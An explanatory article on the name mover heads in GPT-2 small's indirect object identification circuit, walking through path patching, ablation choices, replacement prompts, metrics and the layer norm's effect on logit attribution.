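# Name mover heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit

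## What are name mover heads, and on what task were they found?

In the indirect object identification task, the language model GPT-2 small is given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and predicts "Mary" as the next word. Name mover heads are three of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of a text to another. At the last word of the prompt, they attend to "Mary", meaning they draw their input mostly from that word, and copy the name into the prediction. Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified and named them in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022).

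Four of the five authors worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and the fifth, Jacob Steinhardt, at both Redwood and UC Berkeley. Researchers in their field, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out which algorithm a trained network's weights carry out. Most earlier work of this kind had either treated simple behaviours in small models or described larger models in broad strokes. Wang and colleagues wanted a detailed account of one natural behaviour in a real language model, from the input words to the output. They traced it to a circuit, a subset of the model's components, with the name mover heads as its last step. (The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild*, which appeared at ICLR in 2023, still counts 28 heads in the circuit. The paper itself has 26.)

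### The task and its prompts

The example sentence opens with a clause that introduces two people. In the main clause, one of them, the subject, gives something to the other, the indirect object. IO stands for the indirect object's name (Mary, the right answer) and S for the subject's name (John, the wrong one). John occurs twice, at positions S1 and S2. END is the last position of the prompt, here the word "to", where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They chose it because it is linguistically meaningful but has a simple rule, which is to answer with the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

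They generated prompts from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", and filled the slots at random from 100 English first names and hand-made lists of common places and objects. In thirteen templates one person gives something to the other, and in two one person says something to the other after a long argument. Each template comes in two name orders. The example above is in BABA order, with the subject first. Swapping the names in the opening clause gives ABBA, the order of the Mary and John sentence. If the prompts had used only one order, the model could have found the right name by its position alone. Every name, place and object is a single token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads as one unit), so prompts from the same template line up position by position.

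A second set of prompts, used as a reference, has the same templates but three unrelated names instead of two, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Kevin gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name occurs twice and nothing makes Anna a better answer than Peter.

### What happens inside GPT-2 small

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. The small version has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to the default settings on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

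For each token of the prompt, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers. The vector starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position, and each layer then reads the vector and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers wrote. In each layer, 12 heads run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream. They are followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions, so "Mary" near the start of the sentence can affect the prediction at "to" only through at least one head.

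What a head does comes in two parts. At each position it spreads a total attention of 1 over that position and all earlier ones, which gives its attention pattern. Then it writes a weighted sum of what it reads at those positions. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, then, leaving normalisation and scaling aside,

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

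Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $h_i$ is the head's output at $i$. The QK matrix determines where the head attends; its name stands for "query", which comes from the reading position, and "key", which comes from the position being read. The OV matrix ("output" and "value") determines what the head writes, given where it attends. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study the two separately, because the output is a linear function of the vectors the head reads when the attention pattern is held fixed. The claim that name mover heads attend to the right name therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that they copy whichever name they attend to.

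After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream at END with the unembedding vector of each token in the vocabulary, written W_U[N] for the name N. The result is that token's logit, or raw score, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The final residual stream is the sum of all components' outputs, so each logit is a sum of their contributions, and we can estimate how much a particular head added to the logits for "Mary" and "John". This decomposition is not quite exact because a layer norm rescales the stream just before the unembedding.

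### How well the model does

The standard measure on this task is the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S, which is positive when the model gives the right name the higher logit. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook from the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, reports the logits for a close variant of the example sentence, in which John is named before Mary and the gift is a bottle of milk. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%, and "John" gets a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.5%. The difference is 2.74. Because the softmax exponentiates logits, "Mary" is about $e^{2.74} \approx 15$ times as likely as "John". The words "the" and "them" score about the same as "John".

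The difference between the two names' logits is a more useful measure than the probability of "Mary", because much of that probability depends on other factors, such as whether the model expects a name at this point or an article or pronoun. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out in the difference. The difference still includes any general preference for one name. In GPT-2 small, a bias in the final layer norm favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit regardless of the sentence. TransformerLens deals with this by using every prompt twice, with each name as the correct answer once. The difference varies widely between prompts, averaging 3.55 over eight of them but ranging from 1.72 to 5.77.

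Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the indirect object (IO) and the subject, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the IO. The IO had a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of cases, though a third word may still have had a higher logit than both. The mean probability of the IO was 49%, with much of the remainder going to words that are neither name.

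GPT-2 small fails more often on some names than on others. Mehta (2024), in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ran the model on all of the roughly 9 million prompts that fit the BABA templates and word lists, and found that it favored S over IO in 1.35% of them, or about 125,000 sentences. Many of these have Lisa as the subject. When Lisa is the subject and Katie is the indirect object, the mean logit difference falls to 0.02, so the model hardly distinguishes the two names. The larger GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large fail on 0.044% and 0.064% of the same prompts. These failures don't undermine the baseline, but an account of how the model succeeds on average may not fit every pair of names. Researchers still use the task. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, report accuracies between 98.9% and 99.8% for GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture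 trained from different random starting weights.

### Knocking components out

One can learn what a head contributes by removing it and running the model again. Removing a head means replacing its output, and the choice of replacement matters a good deal.

The crudest choice is zero ablation, which sets the output to 0, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they tried it. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, in which case removing it disrupts more than the information being studied. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies across those prompts, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that it is passing on a name.

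Wang and colleagues first took the average over IOI prompts, and found that knocking out the heads that detect the repeated name had very little effect. Because every IOI prompt repeats a name, the average still contained the information that some name was repeated, though not which one, and this was enough to help the rest of the model. They therefore switched to averages over the three-name prompts, which don't repeat a name. They computed these averages separately for each template, because a given position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

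Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt, drawn at random, instead of an average. The replacement is a value the head actually produces, but it carries details of the donor prompt. If the donor's answer was Peter, the replacement makes the model more likely to answer Peter. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this "spoofing", as opposed to deleting information, and they measured how much of it each method causes on the IOI task. For each attention head and MLP, they searched for the constant replacement that harms the model's predictions least. For the median component, this minimum harm was 11% of the harm from zero ablation, 18% of that from resample ablation and 32% of that from averaging over prompts with other names, as Wang and colleagues did. By this measure, averaging over the three-name prompts is much less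 harmful than zero ablation, but it still makes a typical component look about three times as important as the best constant does.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put ablation methods on a common scale, where +1 is a component's normal output, 0 is output with the task signal removed and −1 is output with the signal reversed. The values for zero and mean ablation depend on the data, while resample ablation should have the same value as the donor prompt. Two studies that report "ablating" the same head may therefore have changed its output differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

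Researchers can also use knockouts to test a proposed circuit, by knocking out everything outside it and checking whether what remains can still do the task. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues knocked out only attention heads and let the MLPs, layer norms and embeddings run as usual. In a side experiment, knocking out any single MLP except the first made little difference, but knocking out all the later ones together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model preferred the wrong name. The circuit describes how information about the names moves between positions but doesn't explain the processing at each position.

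### The proposed algorithm and the circuit

Wang and colleagues propose that the model's procedure amounts to three steps:

1. Find all the names that have occurred so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The algorithm outputs the name that occurs only once. This rule is slightly different from the task's definition, under which the correct answer is the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Both rules always give the same name in ordinary IOI prompts, so good performance on those prompts doesn't show which rule the model follows.

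The difficult step is dropping the repeated name. Counting names from END is hard because, according to TransformerLens, a head there that gives 0.3 of its attention to each of two Johns writes much the same thing as a head that gives 0.6 to a single John. Detecting the repetition is much easier at S2, where the model only has to check whether the current token has occurred before. The result must then reach END in time to affect which name the model copies.

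The circuit does this with 26 heads in seven classes. (Head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero.) Three duplicate token heads, 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0, attend from S2 back to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before. Two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, copy information about the subject's name onto the token just after S1. Four induction heads, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9, attend from S2 to that token and so also detect the repetition. Four S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, carry the result from S2 to END, where they steer later heads' attention away from the subject. The three name mover heads, 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, attend from END to the remaining name and raise its logit. Two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Eight backup name mover heads, 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9, take on more of the copying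 when the three name mover heads are removed.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backward through the layers from the logits, so the name mover heads were among the first components they found. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths.

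## How did path patching single out three heads?

Path patching is a narrower form of activation patching. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, replace one head's output with its output on another prompt, and let everything after that head recompute. The resulting change in the logit difference is the head's total effect, which combines its direct and indirect effects. The effect is direct if the head's output changes the logits without passing through another head, and indirect if a later head uses that output and changes the logits in turn. Because the total effect doesn't separate the two, it is a poor guide to the last step of a circuit.

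### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose that head A directly adds 2.0 to the logit difference and also passes on information that a later head, B, uses to add another 1.0. Nothing else contributes, so the logit difference is 3.0. (These numbers are invented.) Now replace A's output with its output on an unrelated prompt. A's 2.0 disappears, and so does B's 1.0, because B recomputes without the information from A. Activation patching therefore measures an effect of 3.0 for A. In path patching, we hold B's output at its value on the original prompt, so only the 2.0 disappears and A's measured effect is 2.0.

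Write the logit difference as $Y(a, b)$, where $a$ is A's output and $b(a)$ is what B writes when A has written $a$. With $a'$ for A's output on the other prompt, the two measurements are

$$\text{total} = Y(a, b(a)) - Y(a', b(a')), \qquad \text{direct} = Y(a, b(a)) - Y(a', b(a)).$$

The only difference is whether B gets to respond.

This matters most for heads that work entirely through others. Suppose an early head C writes nothing useful to the logits but supplies the information that both A and B use. Activation patching gives C an effect of 3.0, the same as A, so those two numbers can't show which head produces the answer, whereas path patching gives C an effect of 0.

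An indirect effect can also be negative. If B wrote an extra 1.7 whenever A failed, activation patching would measure an effect of only 0.3 for A, although A still contributes 2.0 directly. One of GPT-2 small's three name mover heads behaves much like A.

### The algorithm step by step

Wang and colleagues' path patching procedure needs an original prompt, a replacement prompt, a sender (the head under study) and a receiver (the place where the head's influence should arrive). To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they used the residual stream after the last layer as the receiver. The original prompt is an ordinary IOI prompt, and the replacement is a three-name prompt from the same template.

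1. Run the model on both prompts and record every head's output.
2. Start a new run on the original prompt. Freeze every head at its recorded output for that prompt, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name prompt.
3. Let the MLPs and layer norms recompute as usual in this run.
4. Save the value that the receiver takes.
5. Run the model on the original prompt once more, put the saved value in at the receiver, and compute everything after it normally.

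The effect of the path from sender to receiver is the drop in logit difference from the untouched model to this last run. When the receiver is the final residual stream, step 5 adds little, because only the last layer norm and the unembedding come after it. Step 5 matters when the receiver is in the middle of the model, such as a later head's query. Wang and colleagues used receivers like this to trace the circuit further back.

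In step 3, a direct path is one that avoids later attention heads, but it may run through any number of MLPs. Head 9.9 writes into the residual stream at END, and the MLPs in layers 9, 10 and 11 then read from that stream. Any response they have to what 9.9 wrote counts towards its direct effect. In the invented example, 0.5 of A's 2.0 might come from an MLP that amplifies A's output, and path patching would still give 2.0. A large direct effect therefore doesn't establish that the head itself writes the name. That needs a separate test, because an MLP could in principle be turning some other signal from the head into the name.

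Freezing the other heads also means the search only has to consider the sender's output at END. Information moves between positions only through heads, so once the others are frozen, whatever the sender writes at "Mary" or "store" can't reach the prediction.

### The search over all heads

Wang and colleagues ran this procedure for every head at END and averaged the logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Patching a head that helps the model choose between the names should lower this average.

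Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching 9.9, 9.6 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference substantially. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two heads, called negative name mover heads, normally reduce it. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 did not have a large effect, even though the behaviour depends on them, because their influence reaches the logits mostly through the name mover heads, like that of head C in the example.

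With ordinary activation patching, 9.9 would have been easy to overlook. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the total effect of all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of IOI and three-name prompts. When they put 9.9's output from the three-name prompt into a run on the IOI prompt, the logit difference fell by only 0.294 on average, ranking the head twelfth. Wang and colleagues used the same kinds of prompts and patched in the same direction, but they froze the later heads and got one of the largest drops. Later heads must therefore make up for most of the loss when they aren't frozen. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead put 9.9's output from the IOI prompt into a run on the three-name prompt, the logit difference rose by 2.575, more than for any other head.

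Path patching does not specify how large an effect must be for a head to count. Wang and colleagues judged this from a plot, where the five heads stood out. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, replaced that judgement with a rule. They kept a head if its effect exceeded the average by a set number of standard deviations, between 1 and 2.5, and made the rule stricter for heads in early layers. They also required at least one effect above a fixed minimum before adding any heads for a given receiver. Working backward from the logits on 100 prompts, they found a circuit of 21 heads for the IOI task, compared with the 26 of Wang and colleagues. The circuit kept 97% of the logit difference when all other heads were set to their outputs on the replacement prompts. They tried several thresholds and chose among the resulting circuits by size and performance, so their head count, like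 that of Wang and colleagues, depends partly on the researchers' choices.

Testing every head separately also takes a lot of computation. For a single receiver, 144 heads and 200 prompt pairs already require 28,800 patched runs. That is manageable in a model this small, but the computation grows quickly with the number of heads and layers. Andersen and colleagues therefore first discarded unpromising heads with a fast pruning method, which shortened the search by 60% to 93% across four models and five tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this left a circuit of 19 heads, 18 of which were in the 21-head version, and the share of the logit difference it kept fell to 82%.

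In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated path patching on GPT-2 small as part of a comparison between English and Chinese models. They found a circuit similar to the original, including negative name mover heads. A Chinese-only model with the same architecture had much the same structure, but without the negative heads.

### From single heads to sets of paths

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study one sender at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to claims about any set of paths from the input to the output. Each hypothesis lists the important paths and predicts that the output will stay the same if we feed a different prompt through all the others.

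They illustrate the idea with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that both add to a residual stream:

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\bigl(x + f_0(x)\bigr).$$

The input $x$ occurs four times in this formula, once for each path to the output. It can go straight through, through $f_0$ only, through $f_1$ only, or through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. Giving each occurrence its own label yields a function with four separate inputs:

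$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\bigl(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\bigr).$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this rewriting "Treeify", because it copies the shared parts of the network until the graph of the computation becomes a tree. If all four inputs are the same prompt, the output is the same as the original network's. To test whether $f_1$ uses $f_0$'s output, we set $x_3$ to a counterfactual prompt and leave the other three inputs at the reference prompt. If the final output hardly changes, the path from $f_0$ through $f_1$ is unimportant.

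The search over heads can be seen as testing 144 hypotheses, one for each head. Each hypothesis is that the head's direct paths to the logits are unimportant, while everything else may matter. The hypotheses for heads 9.9, 9.6, 10.0, 10.7 and 11.10 fail clearly.

To score larger hypotheses, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare the network's output $G(x_r)$ on a reference prompt with the output $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ when the unimportant paths carry a counterfactual prompt $x_c$. With $\delta$ as some measure of how far two outputs differ, the average unexplained effect (AUE) of a hypothesis $H$ is

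$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta\bigl(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\bigr)\bigr].$$

They divide it by the average total effect (ATE), which is the change from switching the whole input to the counterfactual prompt:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathrm{ATE}}, \qquad \mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta\bigl(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\bigr)\bigr].$$

In the example with heads A and B, one hypothesis is that only A's direct path matters. Cutting the path through B lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.0, so the unexplained effect is 1.0. Switching the whole input lowers the logit difference to 0, so the total effect is 3.0. The hypothesis therefore explains 2.0 of the 3.0, or 67% of the total effect.

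Researchers can find the heads with the largest effects on a behaviour and still miss much of how it works. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before, in a two-layer model without MLPs. The simplest version of the account explained 28.2% of the effect on the model's loss. The figure rose to 73.5% after they added paths through other first-layer heads, then a longer stretch of context, and finally one head's tendency to repeat earlier tokens whether or not the sequence matched.

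Another difference is that the AUE adds up the size of the change on each prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues' head search used the change in the average logit difference. In an average, a head that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half shows no effect. This is sometimes useful. For example, a head that always favours the more recently mentioned name, regardless of which name is the indirect object, would help in one name order and hurt in the other. But averaging could also hide a head that contributes on some templates and does damage on others.

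Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say their score measures whether the listed paths are sufficient, not whether the list is complete. In their example, a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any majority can reproduce the outcome, so a hypothesis that lists a bare majority gets a perfect score even though it leaves out components that do the same job. A low score for unexplained effect also holds only for the kind of prompt tested, because paths that cancel out or stay inactive on those prompts may matter on others.

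### The choice of replacement prompt

Zhang and colleagues warn that the circuit researchers find depends heavily on how they define the prompt pairs. Patching can only reveal heads whose output differs between the two prompts, so the choice of replacement prompt determines which information the search can trace.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed how much this matters for the three name mover heads. They used ordinary activation patching, without freezing later heads. They ran GPT-2 small on an altered prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the original prompt, and measured how much this restored the right answer. They averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect.

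In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda replaced only S2 with the other name, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". In another, they kept S2 and replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured recovery by both the logit difference and the probability of the original answer. The table lists the heads they detected.

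| What they replaced | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2, with the other name | logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S2, with the other name | probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| S1 and IO, with random names | logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S1 and IO, with random names | probability | 9.9 | none |

Changing S2 reveals an induction head (5.5), three of the four S-inhibition heads and only one of the three name mover heads. The altered prompt still contains both names and differs only in which one occurs twice. Restoring a head that carries this information to END can redirect several later heads at once, so it has a large total effect. Restoring 9.6 or 10.0 alone recovers much less.

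When the opening clause names Anna and Peter, "Mary" does not appear in the prompt. An S-inhibition head can steer attention towards a position, but it can't supply the missing name. A restored head can raise the logit of "Mary" only if its output already carries that name. Using the logit difference as the measure, this experiment detected only the three name mover heads and the two negative ones.

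Zhang and Nanda left the later heads free, patched in the opposite direction and used a fixed threshold, yet they found the same five heads. This is good evidence that the original result is not an artefact of path patching. However, both searches used replacements that remove the names themselves, and changing only S2 would have given a different picture of the circuit.

Zhang and Nanda also tried adding random noise to the embedding of S2 instead of replacing names with other names. The results were less trustworthy. Measured by probability, duplicate token head 0.10 appeared to hurt the model's performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. The name mover heads also behaved unusually, putting an average of 0.26 of their attention on IO and 0.21 on S1, compared with 0.58 on IO for intact prompts. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise puts the model in a state that did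 not occur in training, and they recommend replacing names with other names where possible.

Even among sensible replacements there is a trade-off. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the ranking of heads from removing each head's information with the ranking from restoring it. When the replacement prompt had the names swapped, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919. With three-name prompts it was only 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it went down to 0.15. They proved that the gap between a head's two scores obeys the bound

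$$|\text{gap}| \le \|\delta_M\| \cdot \|\delta_B\| \cdot \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output when the prompt changes, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and the last factor is the curvature of $\Psi$, the computation from that point to the logit difference. The first two factors are small when the prompts are similar.

Swapped names look like the better choice by this standard, but they also hide part of the circuit. Induction head 5.5 ranks second when one removes its information with three-name prompts, but falls outside the top 26 with swapped names. Swapped prompts still repeat one name, so patching from them preserves the signal that a name has occurred before, which three-name prompts remove. (Zhang and Nanda did detect 5.5 when they changed S2 alone and patched in the restoring direction.) Three-name prompts reveal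 such heads, but a head's total effect then depends strongly on the direction of patching. Freezing the later heads removes much of that dependence from the search for direct effects, though the MLPs and the final layer norm can still respond.

### The choice of metric

The table also shows that four of the five heads disappear from the results when one replaces S1 and IO and measures probability instead of the logit difference.

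Probabilities can't fall below zero, which makes harmful heads hard to detect. After Zhang and Nanda changed S2, the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a negative name mover head could lower it by at most 0.03. The mean effect across heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a harmful head had to reach about −0.027 to count as detected, which would remove nearly all of the remaining probability. Head 11.10 reached −0.022 and was not detected. With full three-name prompts, the probability of the original answer starts at 0.0005, and neither negative head is detectable. Both are still detectable with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

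A similar problem affects helpful heads. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies the odds of that token by about 2.7. If "Mary" starts at a probability of 0.0005, this raises it to about 0.0014, a change too small to stand out. If it starts at 0.5, the same logit increase raises it to 0.73. A head's apparent importance therefore depends on how likely the answer already was, which probably explains why only the strongest of the three name mover heads remained in the last row of the table.

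The floor is a problem only when an experiment starts from an altered prompt and tries to restore the answer. Wang and colleagues started from intact prompts, where the average probability of the right name is far from both 0 and 1, so it can rise or fall. They might well have found the negative heads with either metric.

The logit difference doesn't change when a head raises the logits of both names equally, so the search could not have found heads that make GPT-2 small predict a name, rather than some other word, after "gave a drink to".

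## Does a head raise the logit of the name it attends to?

Path patching did not show whether heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 write the name themselves. Wang and colleagues first measured where the heads attend, and found that at END they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the IO token. The Mary and John sentence has 14 tokens, so an even spread would give each token 0.07. Wang and colleagues therefore hypothesized that the heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to.

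A head can attend to a name without copying it. According to TransformerLens, a head that attends to a token reads the residual stream at that position, which may contain much besides the token. For example, a head that attends to a full stop may be picking up a summary of the sentence that earlier layers stored there. By layer 9, nine layers have already written to the stream at "Mary", so the heads that attend there may pick up something other than the name.

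### The logit score

To check this, Wang and colleagues took the dot product of a head's output with a name's unembedding vector. For head $i$ on prompt $X$ and name $N$, the logit score is

$$s_N = \langle h_i(X),\, W_U[N] \rangle,$$

where $h_i(X)$ is the head's output at END. A large positive score means that the output points in the direction that raises the logit of $N$. Since the score uses only what the head itself writes, no later MLP can contribute to it.

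They then plotted this score against the head's attention to the name. Each prompt gives two points per head, one for IO and one for S. For S, they added the attention to S1 and S2 because both positions hold the same name. More attention to a name went with a higher score for that name (correlation above 0.81, N = 500). The relation is reversed for the negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10.

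### Why copying predicts this pattern

Because a head's output is an attention-weighted sum over positions, the logit score is one too. With $A_j$ for the attention from END to position $j$,

$$s_N = \sum_j A_j\, c_j(N), \qquad c_j(N) = W_U[N]^T\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The number $c_j(N)$ is how strongly the head would push towards $N$ if it put all its attention on position $j$. (This leaves out the layer norm that the head applies to its input.) When we separate the positions that hold the name from the rest, we get

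$$s_N \approx A_N\, c_{\text{own}} + \sum_{j \,\notin\, N} A_j\, c_j(N).$$

Here $A_N$ is the total attention to $N$, and $c_{\text{own}}$ is the copying strength, or how strongly the head raises a name's logit when it attends to that name. If the copying strength is large and about the same for every name, and the other positions add little, the points should lie near a straight line with slope $c_{\text{own}}$.

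Suppose a head has a copying strength of 20. When it attends to one name, it also raises the other name's logit with a strength of 2, because the unembedding vectors of names resemble each other. Other words contribute nothing. The table gives the head's scores on three prompts (all numbers are invented).

| Attention to Mary | Attention to John | Score for Mary | Score for John |
|---|---|---|---|
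| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 × 20 + 0.15 × 2 = 12.3 | 0.15 × 20 + 0.60 × 2 = 4.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 10.2 |

The six points lie close to a line. The difference between the two scores is 18 times the difference in attention: $s_{\text{Mary}} - s_{\text{John}} = (20 - 2)(A_{\text{Mary}} - A_{\text{John}})$. In the first row this is 18 × 0.45 = 8.1. A head that copies in this way helps the model exactly when it attends more to the right name than to the wrong one.

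A different head might only signal that some name should come next, pushing towards both names with a strength of 8 whichever one it attends to. On the first prompt, it attends four times as much to Mary as to the other name, but gives both the same score, 0.75 × 8 = 6.0. It therefore adds nothing to the logit difference, even though its attention pattern is the same as the copying head's.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses the same product of attention and write strength to find heads that retrieve facts from long texts. In the paper's illustration, one head puts 0.30 of its attention on the relevant phrase but writes at right angles to the answer's unembedding vector, so its score is about 0. Another head puts only 0.08 of its attention there but scores 1.3.

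### What else could produce the correlation

Including both names in the plot matters. With IO points alone, the head that signals "some name" could also show a correlation, because its score for Mary rises whenever its total attention to names rises. The S points would reveal the difference, because they would have equally high scores at much lower attention.

But pooling the two kinds of points can also create a correlation. Suppose the IO points average 0.6 in attention and 12 in score, the S points average 0.15 and 4, and each cluster has standard deviations of 0.1 in attention and 2 in score. Even if attention and score were unrelated within each cluster, the correlation over all the points would be 0.82. A head could produce this pattern by writing the right name with about the same strength however much it attended to it, perhaps because an earlier head had already brought the name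 to END. Wang and colleagues report one lower bound for the correlation rather than separate figures for IO and S, so that bound alone doesn't rule this out.

The S points would be the more informative of the two, because John is the wrong answer. A head that writes more of "John" when it attends more to "John" is copying the name rather than only passing on an answer that the model has already worked out. Such copying occurs elsewhere in the circuit, in backup name mover head 11.2, which attends more to S1 than to IO and writes mostly in the direction of the subject's name. However, adding S1 and S2 together makes the S points a little harder to interpret, because by layer 9 the residual stream at S2 also contains the signal that the name is a repeat, and a head may write something different from each position.

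A head's attention weights also sum to 1, so a head that attends more to "Mary" attends less to other positions. The slope therefore measures the difference between what the head writes from the name's position and what it writes from the positions that lose attention. Suppose a head wrote nothing from "Mary" but contributed −10 to the score for "Mary" from every other position, weighted by attention. Its score would be $-10(1 - A_{\text{Mary}})$, which rises from −9 to −4 as attention to "Mary" rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The score would correlate perfectly with attention even though the head copies nothing.

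The plot also can't show that the heads copy names in general. All the prompts come from the same templates and list of first names, and on most of them the heads attend mainly to the right answer. We can't tell from the plot what the heads would do with a surname, a city, or a first name in a different kind of sentence. To test for general copying, Wang and colleagues used a separate measure, the copy score, which applies the OV matrix to a name without using an attention pattern.

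### The missing layer norm

The logit score is not yet a contribution to the logit, because GPT-2 small applies a layer norm to the final residual stream $r$ before the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{LN}(r) = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta .$$

The layer norm subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their dot products are not properly scaled because they omit this step. They tried several ways of including it, found them complicated, and got similar correlations and scatter plots.

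Only the layer norm's division by $\sigma$ causes difficulty, because $\sigma$ depends on everything in the stream. TransformerLens merges the mean subtraction and the gain into the model's weights, and the bias only adds a constant to each logit. On a single prompt, $\sigma$ is the same for both names, so it can't change which one a head favours. But $\sigma$ varies between prompts, and the contributions vary with it. With the scores of 12.3 and 4.2 from the table, a $\sigma$ of 10 would give contributions of 1.23 and 0.42 logits, and a $\sigma$ of 15 would give 0.82 and 0.28. Leaving out $\sigma$ can therefore move points up or down in the scatter plot, which compares prompts.

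The usual remedy, called direct logit attribution, is to keep $\sigma$ fixed at the value it had when the model processed the prompt and divide each component's dot product by it. The contributions of all components then add up to the logits exactly, apart from the constant bias. In TransformerLens's analysis of its eight IOI prompts, nearly all of the logit difference came from the attention heads in layer 9, mainly 9.6 and 9.9. Later attention layers reduced it, and head 10.7 alone multiplied the odds of the wrong name over the right one by about seven. The MLPs contributed very little directly, so it is unlikely that the large direct effects in the path patching experiment came from MLPs that turned some other signal into a name.

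### When the scale does not stay fixed

If we actually remove a head's output $h$ from the final stream, $\sigma$ changes to a new value $\sigma'$, and this rescales what all the other components wrote. Let $u$ be the unembedding vector with the gain and mean subtraction merged into it. The direct logit attribution (DLA) and the direct effect (DE) of the removal are then

$$\mathrm{DLA} = \frac{u \cdot h}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathrm{DE} = \mathrm{DLA} + u \cdot (r - h)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\right).$$

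The extra term grows with the rest of the model's contribution to the logit. Suppose a head's attribution is 0.5, the rest of the model contributes 15, and removing the head shrinks $\sigma$ by 1%. The rest of the model's contribution rises to 15.15, so the logit falls by only 0.35, and the attribution is 43% too high.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of general text, using the logit of the correct next token. The average error was 49% of the average direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

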